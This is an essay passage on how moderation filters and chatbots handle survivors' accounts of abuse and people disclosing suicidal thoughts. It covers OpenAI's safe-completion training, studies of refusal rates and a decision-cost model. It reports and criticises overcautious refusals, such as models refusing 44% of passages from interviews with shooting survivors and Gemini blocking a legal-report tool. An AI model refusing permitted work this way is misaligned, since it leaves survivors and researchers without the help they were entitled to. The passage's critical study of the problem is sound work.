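Microsoft's own content filter comes closer to an exemption. Its "safe" level covers sensitive terms in general use and in journalistic, scientific, medical and similar professional contexts. A survivor's post might qualify as general use, but the list doesn't explicitly include personal accounts, an omission that seems easy to fix.

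### Guessing at a stranger's purpose

A classifier usually has no information about the writer, and its input may be a single message. If two users type the same request for examples of an abuser's threats, one to recognise such threats and the other to send them, the classifier can't tell the users apart, however well it was trained.

Supporters can reply that classification doesn't require knowing anyone's private motives. The AIMS annotators described only the goal that the text supported. By that standard, both users want examples of threats, and the service has to choose one policy for everyone who sends that message. Many survivors also make their purpose obvious, for example by pasting in an account of an assault and asking for a police statement.

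Cisco's proposal would involve reading the whole conversation, which adds evidence about what the writer wants. The user who wants to recognise threats may already have described her relationship, and if she hasn't, the chatbot can ask. A determined liar could still deceive the chatbot by inventing a history or imitating a survivor's way of writing. Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts and warn that their gains may not carry over to longer conversations.

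Leading models still disagree on some cases even when they are given long definitions and full conversations. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of these cases and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same document, and a person could settle the case only by deciding in advance how suspicious to be of the user. The harassment definition includes an instruction meant to fix this, which is to flag only when every required element is "unambiguously present", but the models interpreted even that instruction differently.

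A service should openly set a policy on how suspicious to be, instead of leaving the choice to whichever model it uses. MLCommons tells the people who grade AILuminate to assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous. The same default would suit a message that might be a survivor's account, because wrongly believing the writer often does little harm. For example, someone who gets help formatting a false police statement about an assault learns nothing new about how to commit one, because he supplied the description himself.

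It is harder to trust users who ask for information they don't already have, and knowing what a user wants is sometimes not enough to decide how to respond. The user who asks about a method (d) has told the chatbot exactly what he wants. A classifier can label his intent correctly, but a flat refusal based on that label would leave him alone with his suicidal thoughts.

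## The case for judging the system's reply instead of the writer

A chatbot, unlike a platform's reviewers, can choose what it writes back. For the user who asks about a method (d), a reply that responds to his suicidal thoughts and leaves the method out would be right if he is in danger tonight, and it would do little harm if he turned out to be a novelist. Supporters of this view think a system rarely has to guess who is writing if its reply is safe for anyone to read and useful to the person most likely to need it.

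The same goes for the two users who type an identical request for examples of an abuser's threats. A chatbot could tell both of them how such threats tend to work and how to recognise them, without writing ready-to-send messages. This would give the woman who wants to recognise threats most of what she needs, while giving very little to the man who wants to send them. She would still lose something, because real wording is easier to recognise than a description.

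### How safe completion works

OpenAI built this idea into GPT-5 in August 2025 under the name *safe completion*. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain it through a mistake by o3, an older OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse. They asked o3 for the same technical information about igniting fireworks in two ways. It fully answered the version that sounded like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The wording changed how o3 judged the user, but the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

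Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a model reads a prompt together with OpenAI's written policy on the subject, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone. It has three kinds of reply to choose from:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
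- general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it;
- a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives, if the model can't safely answer any part of the request.

In the second stage, the model writes replies and receives a reward for each one:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A reply that follows the policy completely gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline replies fall in between. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals.

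With invented scores, three replies to the question about a method might compare like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the method | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Says only that it can't help | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Withholds the method, responds to what he has said and asks whether he is safe | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Under refusal training, the second reply would earn full marks because the model correctly refused. Under safe completion, it earns almost nothing.

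OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Its models used to refuse any prompt that came too close to asking for advice on breaking the law. The newer test is whether the reply would make harmful action materially easier, so a model can answer a question about car thieves' most effective tactics with a broad overview of well-known ones.

The writer's intent still matters, but only when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, such as blowing up a building. The model should then decline even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise. OpenAI wrote this rule for crimes against other people, and it would be the wrong rule for the user in example (d).

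### OpenAI's results

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which is a more realistic test but a messier one, because GPT-5 was a better model in many other ways. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people judged each pair of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| People's judgements | Refusal training | Safe completion |
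|---|---|---|
| Experimental models: replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Experimental models: more helpful of the two replies | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: more helpful of the two replies | 32% | 56% |

Automated grading showed a similar pattern on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Between the experimental models, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about wrongdoing, although the unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than before.

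This is good evidence that judging replies works better than choosing between complying and refusing. But the prompts concerned wrongdoing, erotica, hate speech and private information. None of the reported categories covers self-harm or people describing abuse, so the results may not apply to survivors.

The grading scale would also need to change for that purpose. It measures helpfulness against the user's stated goal, and a reply that offers wellbeing guidance without advancing that goal scores only 2 out of 4. The best reply to someone asking for a suicide method would therefore get a mediocre score. The training reward avoids this problem by counting indirect help.

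### Written rules and the police statement

Safe completion handles the police statement (b) well only if the policy behind the safety score handles it well. Suppose the policy counts any graphic description of an assault as a partial violation. A faithful statement might then score 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, for a reward of 0.4. A version that describes the injuries vaguely might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model would learn to soften survivors' statements, and nobody would count this as a refusal.

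The early-2025 Model Spec addressed this in its rule on transforming user-supplied text. As thezvi summarises it, the rule covered sensitive personal data, which a police statement often contains, but not sexual content involving minors. A woman reporting an assault that happened when she was 30 could therefore get help with her statement, but if she were reporting what someone did to her at 13, the result would depend on whether the model took her account for sexual content. The Oversight Board and Meta disagreed about nearly the same question in the Swedish case.

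OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, lists faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation first. The others, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), are honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

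In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the spec's absolute prohibitions hadn't changed and that the new version was similar to the old one in practice. A reversal on text supplied by users is therefore unlikely.

Under a new passage that applies to both chatbot examples, a model should consider how users might feel about a request after more thought. It can raise things they may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as their decision. So a chatbot drafting the police statement could mention that the police will probably ask about dates, but it shouldn't decide for the survivor that reporting is a bad idea.

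This principle is harder to apply to someone who is suicidal, because respecting their immediate wishes could kill them. The early-2025 version had separate rules about not encouraging self-harm and trying to prevent imminent real-world harm. Firm boundaries like these are appropriate when discussing methods, while the principle about reflection can guide the rest of the conversation.

Mowshowitz also thinks the new version differs more than the old one from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action. A definite rule on text a user supplies gives a survivor something to cite when a chatbot wrongly refuses her, but a model that relies on judgement may do better when the rule doesn't cover her case, as with the woman reporting abuse from her childhood.

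OpenAI judges writers as well as replies. Its safeguards guide its models to take extra care with users under 18 when the subject is self-harm, suicide or graphic content, so OpenAI has to judge the writer's age. Its *Usage policies* (2026) also warn that people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access to its services. A survivor could get a good reply and still lose access if a separate system misjudged her.

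### Replies to people with suicidal thoughts

The most direct test of such replies comes from Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*. They gave eight language models 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a dataset built for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labeled as self-harm. Each model answered every post under four conditions:

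1. *Baseline.* The model received the post and an instruction to respond with kindness, clarity and helpful information.
2. *Label only.* The model also received labels for what the post contained, such as loneliness, self-hate or self-harm.
3. *Protocol only.* The model received no labels but had instructions that clinicians had helped to write.
4. *Both.* The model received the labels and the protocol.

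The protocol has three levels of concern. In a crisis, the reply should be brief. It should express concern for the person's safety, acknowledge their distress, give emergency and helpline numbers, encourage them to contact someone they trust and ask whether they are safe now. It shouldn't offer coping exercises or general advice. At the middle level, the model should respond to the details of what the person wrote, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, mention the helpline and perhaps suggest one simple coping step. At the lowest level, it should offer empathy and practical help without bringing up suicide unnecessarily.

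GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then scored the replies with the model and condition hidden. Replies counted as refusals if they declined to help, only referred the person elsewhere, or offered sympathy that would fit almost any post. GPT-5-nano also answered 29 yes-or-no questions about possible faults in each reply, such as missing signs of suicide risk or abuse, giving inaccurate information, or agreeing with a harmful belief. A reply with at least one fault counted as risky.

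These are the results for the Reddit posts, in percentages of replies:

| Model | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, label only | Risky, baseline | Risky, label only | Risky, protocol only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 18.6 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 1.2 | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 | 1.2 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5 | 0.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 |
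| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4 | 0.6 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 |

Refusal was mostly a problem for two small models. Phi-4-mini had the highest refusal rate, 28.4% on the posts from X, while five of the eight models stayed below 3% on every dataset. MedGemma, which Google built for medical use, almost never refused but had the highest share of risky replies. Most of the faults were failures to notice or respond to what the person had disclosed.

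Giving the models a label for what a post contained generally made them more willing to engage, but on the Reddit posts, the share of risky replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and didn't fall significantly for any. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Gemma-3-27B missed fewer signs of distress in the X posts once it had the label, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Its mistakes included irrelevant sources of support and inappropriate advice to escalate.

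A model can correctly identify a text as being about self-harm and still respond badly, so better classification may not be enough.

The protocol worked much better. It significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets on its own, and in all 24 with the labels added. The two exceptions without labels were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-3.8-Flash on the posts from X. Gemini's overall rate of risky replies hardly changed, but its failures to respond to signs of distress rose from 7.8% to 15.2%. Those failures disappeared when the labels were added. Without labels, each model had to choose the level of concern itself, and Gemini may have put some of these posts at the lowest level, where the protocol has the model avoid mentioning suicide unless the post calls for it.

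So classification helps when the model also has instructions on how to respond. Phi-4-mini also improved, refusing 10.7% of the Reddit posts with the protocol alone but only 0.7% when classification was added.

The size of the improvement should be discounted somewhat, because the protocol covers much of what the scoring questions measure. GPT-5-nano checked whether replies missed a suicide risk or gave inaccurate resources, and the protocol includes the helpline number and an instruction to address the risk. A good reply to someone in crisis should do both, so the improvement is probably real. But different questions might reveal other problems. Someone who came to a chatbot to talk might experience a scripted crisis reply of under 150 words as a soft refusal, even though Goel and colleagues would count it as engagement if it responded to the specifics of the post.

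The posters were also writing to other people rather than to a chatbot, and each model replied only once. The posts are closer to the first part of example (d), the weeks of suicidal thoughts, than to its closing question about a method. Goel and colleagues think a firm refusal may be right for that question, provided the model doesn't also refuse to discuss the distress around it.

### A shared signal for refusal

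Goel and colleagues investigated why a model would refuse someone who is only describing how they feel. They examined six of the models whose internal workings are open to researchers. These models represent text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average numbers for ordinary harmful instructions with those for harmless ones and treated the difference as a signal associated with refusal. They excluded instructions about suicide and self-harm.

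The signal distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly in all six models. It also predicted which disclosures the two models with high refusal rates would refuse. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that the signal is stronger for a randomly chosen refused disclosure than for a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For explicit refusals, the scores were 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini.

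A signal derived without any examples about suicide was often stronger when a model was about to turn away someone describing suicidal thoughts. This suggests that refusals of disclosures come partly from a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, though Goel and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove the models interpret such posts as harmful requests.

The finding may not hold for every model. The other four models refused too few disclosures for most of these tests. Gemma-3-27B fitted the pattern on the one dataset that allowed a check, but for gpt-oss-20b the signal predicted refusals fairly well on one dataset and no better than chance on another.

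Suppressing the signal in the two high-refusal models reduced refusals but did not make the replies safer. The clinicians' protocol also reduced refusals, and it improved the replies in ways the change in the signal couldn't explain. A company that wants to treat people in distress better therefore has to teach its models how to answer them, as well as when not to refuse.

### What survivors want from a reply

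A good reply to a suicidal person may not be a good reply to someone describing an assault. For *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences*, Mayer, Peterson and colleagues interviewed 51 American survivors between 2020 and 2022 about the reactions they wanted from other people. Twenty had disclosed only in person, 17 had disclosed both in person and online, and 14 had told nobody but described what they would hope for.

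Survivors who told someone in person wanted the listener to acknowledge what had happened and how hard it had been since. They wanted support for whatever they decided to do, whether pressing charges or telling nobody else. Above all, they wanted to hear that it wasn't their fault.

The survivors didn't want pity, unsolicited advice or very emotional reactions. One woman said that matter-of-fact responses had helped most, because people who broke down crying made her feel she had caused their pain. Another described a friend telling her that what she had experienced was technically rape, before she was ready to accept that. People who posted online appreciated private messages of support and disliked judgement, disbelief and probing for details.

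Some of this should be easy for a chatbot, such as staying calm, saying that the assault wasn't the survivor's fault and leaving the next decision to her. It can also use her own words for what happened instead of a legal term she hasn't chosen. Survivors who posted online liked hearing from people who had been through something similar, but a chatbot can't honestly offer that.

Other preferences, such as not getting unrequested advice, conflict with how companies make chatbots safe. A survivor may want someone to listen and get a list of helplines instead. That is worth tolerating when her life may be in danger, but it's a poor default when she is describing something that happened ten years ago. This is a reason not to use the crisis protocol for every distressing message.

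Probing for details is hard to avoid with the police statement, because it needs dates, places and a sequence of events. If the survivor's account leaves some of these out, the chatbot could draft the statement with blanks, explain why the police may want the missing facts and let her decide what to add. She would then get the document she asked for without having to answer questions first.

Mayer and colleagues didn't study chatbots or test whether the preferred reactions improved anyone's health. In the earlier research they cite, some studies link positive reactions to fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, while others find no effect on distress. Their volunteers were also mostly white women and made up 6.6% of a larger survey sample. But people's preferences matter in their own right when the aim is to support them, and these preferences are fairly specific guidance for writing a reply.

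### How models word a refusal

A chatbot will still have to decline some requests, and many models do so in a way that would serve survivors poorly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied at least partly with 21% of them. When they didn't comply, most models usually said the request was harmful, improper or illegal, rather than citing their own rules or limitations. They often offered safer alternatives but did less to show understanding or preserve the user's dignity.

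A moral rebuke may be reasonable when someone asks for help with stalking. But if a model mistakes a survivor's message for a harmful request and responds with the same kind of rebuke, the refusal implies that she was wrong to write down what happened to her. Survivors in the interviews wanted to hear almost the opposite. The prompts in this study were harmful, so models may refuse accounts of abuse more gently. Even so, a company could reduce the damage from mistaken refusals by having its models cite a limit on what they can write instead of criticising the user.

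Li and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred replies that gave safe general information but withheld the dangerous details over direct, unexplained refusals. Such replies are close to what safe completion aims for.

### Who judges the replies

All three evaluations of chatbot replies relied heavily on language models as judges, although OpenAI also had people rate a large sample. Li and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.5, against human labels. It agreed with people 95% of the time on whether a reply complied, but only 83% of the time (kappa 0.61) on whether a refusal provided a useful alternative. Safe completion depends on that second judgement, because a refusal earns a high reward only if it helps the user in some other way.

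The judge's errors also matter more in training than in testing. A judge that undervalues faithful police statements would give a misleading score in a test, but in training it would teach the model to write worse statements. Human review of replies to survivors would help, particularly if some of the reviewers work with survivors. Even then, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, low risk scores don't show that a reply felt supportive or led anyone to seek help.

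Training a model to reply well to survivors does not help if a classifier in front of the model blocks every message that mentions sexual violence. Companies that adopt safe completion therefore also need to loosen these filters, or have them trigger a review or a banner instead of a refusal.

Judging the reply does not fully settle the case of the invented scene of sexual violence (c), because the reply is itself the depiction and the company still has to decide how much graphic detail to allow. A model can compromise, for example by writing about the aftermath without depicting the assault, but that still applies the rule about detail, only to the model's writing instead of the user's.

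Judging the reply is least useful for social networks. When a woman posts about her ex-partner (a), there is no reply to make safe. Other people will read the post itself, so the platform has to decide whether to leave it up. It can still improve its own messages to users. A notice that explains a removal and links to support is better than a bare reference to community guidelines, like the one TikTok showed people who searched for the German word for rape.

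## How often survivors are turned away, and what each error costs

People who think services often turn survivors away will want exemptions or better replies, while those who think it is rare may accept a few mistakes to keep forbidden material out. Nobody seems to have published the most useful figure, the share of survivors' accounts that platforms and chatbots remove, hide or refuse. The best evidence comes from related cases, where the figures differ enormously.

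### Posts about racism on a neighbourhood platform

Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied real posts from a social network for neighbours. The Russell Sage Foundation's summary of a grant to two of the researchers, *Double Jeopardy*, names Nextdoor as the platform they planned to study. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including what were then the latest language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, and so did human users.

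In a doctoral thesis on the same question, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) compared these posts with negative posts unrelated to race. The comparison makes it unlikely that the algorithms and users were simply reacting to bad news. The algorithms may still have reacted to individual words, since people who describe racism have to mention race and often repeat what someone said to them. This is less likely to explain the users' reactions, because people can usually tell an insult from a report of one. Some users may have disliked seeing the accusation in a neighbourhood forum, or not believed it.

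These findings compare how often two kinds of post are flagged, and the relative difference can be large even when both rates are low. If an algorithm flagged 1% of ordinary complaints and 3% of accounts of racism (invented figures), it would flag the accounts three times as often but still leave 97% of them alone. A flagged post also isn't necessarily removed. So the study is good evidence that moderation is biased against people who disclose racism, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a survivor of assault is to lose her post.

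Lee and colleagues also found in an experiment that Black Americans who witnessed the suppression viewed the community and their place in it more negatively. The thesis similarly found that onlookers felt more alienated from the community and the platform. Removing a survivor's post can therefore harm people other than its author. A woman who notices that the ex-partner post (a) has disappeared may decide not to write about her own relationship, though the experiment concerned racism and didn't test this.

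The researchers then reworded the guidelines about what to flag, and people across the political spectrum silenced fewer disclosures. This is encouraging because rewriting a guideline takes far fewer resources than retraining a model. The result also suggests that some human mistakes come from poor instructions, which fits the Oversight Board's complaint about terms that Meta never defined.

This kind of bias extends beyond posts about racism. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) audits five moderation services on seven datasets, covering nine identity groups. The services were more likely to wrongly suppress text about seven of the groups than text unrelated to identity. The reasons differed by group, and the services were more likely to flag disability-related content for self-harm or health reasons. Someone describing life with chronic pain could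 therefore trigger a self-harm filter without mentioning self-harm.

### Interviews with men who survived shootings

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure concerning survivors' own words. The study used interviews of about an hour each with 21 Black men who had been admitted to a trauma centre in the Washington, DC area with violent injuries. Social scientists normally read such transcripts and label passages with themes, called codes. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could do this.

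They ran two Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, on university servers to protect the men's privacy. In most experiments, they split the transcripts into passages of about a paragraph. A typical prompt told the model that it was an African American studies anthropologist analysing interviews with gun violence survivors, and asked it to list the themes in an excerpt.

Across 118 experiments, the models refused an average of 44% of these requests, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between experiments. The analysis lost up to 65% of what some of the men had said.

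The most common reason given in the refusals was that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. In some cases the models refused to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", or to "sexualize or objectify survivors of firearm violence". These refusals would suit a request for a harmful depiction, but the prompt contained a survivor's account and a plain research task. Zhu and colleagues used keyword searches to sort the reasons, and the reason a model gives may not be what caused it to refuse. Still, the wording is worrying because it suggests the models may have mistaken the account for a request for a harmful depiction.

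Dialect seems to have made refusals more likely. Explicit language and African American English, especially one racial slur, almost guaranteed a refusal, although the men weren't using the word to demean anyone. Profanity, the slur and the dialect often occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A cleaner test would rewrite the passages in standard English without changing their content, then compare the refusal rates.

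The models also often refused passages about sex and race. Those were central subjects of the original interviews, so the refusals removed some of what the researchers most wanted to know.

Across the experiments, the share of refusals had almost no correlation with either measure of quality. In the best experiments, the models' initial lists of themes covered all 11 of the main themes that human readers had found, partly because the models produced thousands of themes and some were bound to match. A charity that used such a model to summarise survivors' statements could check the summary, find nothing obviously missing, and never learn that the model had skipped nearly half of what people said.

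The 44% refusal rate may not apply to other tasks or newer models. Both models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards. When Goel and colleagues gave the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model posts by suicidal people, it refused 12.9%, while Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, refused 0.4%. The drop from 44% to 12.9% is probably due largely to differences in the task and prompt, and the drop to 0.4% suggests that a better model would remove much of the problem. However, organisations that handle confidential accounts have a reason to run small models on their own machines, as these researchers did, and some won't replace a model that appears to work.

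### What the companies' figures cover

The companies' own figures are far lower, including Anthropic's for its late-2025 models.

| Who measured it | What the model received | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Passages from interviews with survivors of shootings | 44% on average |
| Goel and colleagues | Reddit posts by people with suicidal thoughts | 0.4% to 21.5%, depending on the model |
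| Anthropic | Benign requests about suicide and self-harm | At most 0.075% |

The highest figure is almost 600 times the lowest, partly because the tests used different models and different texts. A question about suicide prevention research, like those in Anthropic's test, is a much easier case than a paragraph in which a man describes being shot. The definitions of refusal also differ. Goel and colleagues counted generic sympathy as a refusal, but a test that looks only for an explicit "I can't help with that" would miss it.

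The 2026 system cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and for GPT-6 Astra don't show how often survivors are turned away. A model could have a very low overall rate of over-refusal and still often refuse a rare kind of message. Company figures on how often models refuse people describing abuse are hard to find.

The evidence is thin, but it seems likely that the leading chatbots now flatly refuse few survivors who simply describe what happened. Soft refusals, and refusals by older models or by filters that sit in front of a model, are harder to quantify.

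### The Gemini update of May 2025

A system's refusal rate can also change suddenly when its model is updated. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was building a tool that turned sexual violence survivors' accounts into structured reports for legal use, nearly the same task as the police statement (b). He told The Register that the tool stopped working after Google released a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* summarises that report.

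Darcy, the developer, said that Google lets developers adjust how strictly Gemini filters certain kinds of content, and that he had set it to allow these accounts. After the update, he said, the model blocked them anyway and even refused general mental health support. He said therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps, and that some users got stuck partway through intake interviews. According to Darcy, the update also broke InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse.

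A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, apparently concerns the same tool. The post says that survivors were getting refusals or "hollow" boilerplate even with every filter off, and that the update had interrupted talks with Google about a five-figure monthly contract.

According to Techzine, Google said it was aware of the report but didn't explain what had changed or why. Other developers complained separately, in threads such as *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, that Google had redirected requests for the March version of the model to the May version without notice. Their complaints support the claim that the model changed while people were relying on it, but not the claims about how many survivors the change affected.

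One forum user replied that the May version was an experimental preview, not meant for production use. This is a fair criticism of building a service for rape survivors on it, but it doesn't explain why the content settings appeared to stop working. Perhaps the settings control a separate filter, and the new model had itself learned to refuse such material. If so, a developer could switch off every filter and still get a refusal.

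Nobody has published how many accounts the tool handled before and after the update, so we can't calculate a refusal rate from the incident. But the incident is a good reason to distrust any rate that a company measured on an earlier version.

### What happens after a refusal

Tang and colleagues studied how refusals affect people. They surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users (41%) had been refused. However, people with a bad experience may have been keener to take part, and the researchers weren't trying to estimate how common refusals are.

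Several of the refusals came from misunderstandings. One man said a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young, and the chatbot told him it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He felt the chatbot was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A woman said she felt shame when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate, and another user compared the experience to losing a friend.

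None of these examples is an account of abuse, but they might apply to such accounts too. Survivors often already blame themselves, and one clinician thought that someone who felt hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". That message could do more harm to someone who has just written down an assault for the first time than to someone asking about alcohol.

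Referrals also caused problems. One participant avoided the American crisis line 988 because a call might lead to a police welfare check. The man with the question about alcohol felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, since he already knew he could see one. Refusals can also lead people to switch services, as one user did in moving from ChatGPT to Gemini. A survivor who does the same might get a better reply or end up with a much less careful service.

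Some refusals did help, however. The user who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow. Participants also rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average ratings were close to the midpoint, at 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. The examples came mostly from online complaints, so typical refusals may be less harmful.

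Clinicians generally supported referring people to human care because they thought a chatbot's replies in a crisis were too unpredictable. But they also saw a lack of follow-up. A therapist who has to call for emergency help may lose a client's trust but can try to rebuild it at the next session, while a chatbot that refuses usually leaves the next step to the user. Participants suggested the chatbot could check in later, or offer a choice between two helplines instead of a single number.

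On social networks, removing a survivor's post can also cut people off from each other. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, a paper mainly about drug-related harm reduction, cites research suggesting that moderating discussions of self-harm may suppress helpful conversations and make support harder to reach.

### What a missed request costs

When a filter misses a request it should have caught, someone can die. Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026) reports that the family of a man who died by suicide after conversations with Gemini sued Google for wrongful death. The suit's claims are allegations, and they concern a series of conversations rather than a single missed request. A month later, Google made crisis hotlines reachable with one touch and kept the link visible throughout a conversation. In *An update on our mental health work*,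 Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) also announced $30 million for crisis helplines around the world.

One post on a public platform can reach many vulnerable readers. Participants in *Public and mental health professionals' perspectives on social media and suicide exposure* stressed that naming methods and locations can contribute to copying.

Most missed requests do far less harm than this. When a chatbot writes an invented scene of sexual violence that the service's rules forbid, usually one user reads something unpleasant that he asked for. The harm is much greater if the scene depicts a real person and he sends it to her, so it makes little sense to weight all these errors equally.

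Companies also have a reason to weigh the two errors differently from everyone else. A missed request can lead to a lawsuit against the company, while a survivor who is refused will usually close the window. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore restrict more survivors' accounts than it should. Legal requirements can add to this tendency. California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines and to report on their protocols for doing so. Tang and colleagues worry that rules like this encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally.

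### A rule for weighing the errors

Suppose a service can only allow a message or restrict it. Let *p* be the probability that the message is a harmful request, *R* the cost of a wrongful restriction and *A* the cost of a missed request. Restricting is a mistake only if the message is an account, and allowing it is a mistake only if the message is a request, so:

expected cost of restricting = (1 − *p*) × *R*

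expected cost of allowing = *p* × *A*

The service should restrict the message when allowing it would cost more, which means when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*. Rearranging gives:

restrict when *p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so neither has to be measured on its own. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the service should restrict a message only if it is more likely than not to be a harmful request. If missing a harmful request is four times as bad as stopping a survivor, the threshold falls to 0.2. At that threshold, the service accepts stopping four survivors to stop one harmful request.

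The police statement probably calls for a high threshold for restriction, since a refusal could leave the survivor without a usable report, while wrongly believing the writer does little harm. If a wrongful restriction is four times as bad as wrongly believing the writer, the threshold is 0.8.

The probability depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on how good the classifier is. Take the invented classifier from earlier, which gets 4% of each kind of message wrong, and vary the number of forbidden requests:

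| Forbidden requests per 1,000 messages | Accounts flagged | Requests flagged | Share of flagged messages that are requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 48 | 56% |
| 20 | 39 | 19 | 33% |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 11% |

With 50 requests per 1,000, blocking everything the classifier flags is justified at both 1:1 and 1:4. With 20, it is justified only at 1:4. With five, it isn't justified at either ratio, because about eight survivors would have their messages blocked for each request stopped. The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows, so a filter that works well on a service where many people seek forbidden material could be a bad choice for a support app.

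### When there is a third option

The rule is too simple for a chatbot, which can also answer part of a message. Say that *R* is 1 and *A* is 4, and that a careful partial reply costs 0.2 if the user is a survivor and 0.4 if the request is harmful. The expected costs are then:

- full answer: 4*p*
- partial reply: 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*
- refusal: 1 − *p*

A full answer is best when *p* is below about 0.05, a partial reply is best between there and about 0.67, and refusal is best above that. If the service could only answer fully or refuse, it would start refusing at 0.2, so a good partial reply spares many survivors a refusal.

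The benefit depends on the partial reply being good. If it is a softened police statement and the survivor's loss is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the range in which it is the best choice shrinks to about 0.14 to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for judging replies is much stronger for the question about a method (d) than for the police statement. Someone describing weeks of suicidal thoughts loses very little when the chatbot leaves out a method.

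Refusal can do harm even when the system has classified the message correctly. The rule assumes that stopping a harmful request does no harm, but a flat refusal can hurt a suicidal person. If that harm is *C*, the threshold rises to *R* / (*R* + *A* − *C*), provided that *C* is smaller than *A*. With *R* at 1, *A* at 4 and *C* at 2, it rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

Asking a question is sometimes better than any of these. Clinicians told Tang and colleagues that they assess suicide risk in steps, asking whether someone has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has attempted suicide before. A chatbot that asks what the user needs can move *p* well away from the threshold with one extra message. The question is a small burden for someone who wants a document, but a larger one for someone who finds questions about an assault intrusive.

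### Which rates would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of blocked messages that are survivors' accounts. A company could estimate it by having trained people review a random sample of the messages its systems blocked. Meta could do this for posts it removes under its rule on adult sexual exploitation, alongside its count of posts that stayed up.

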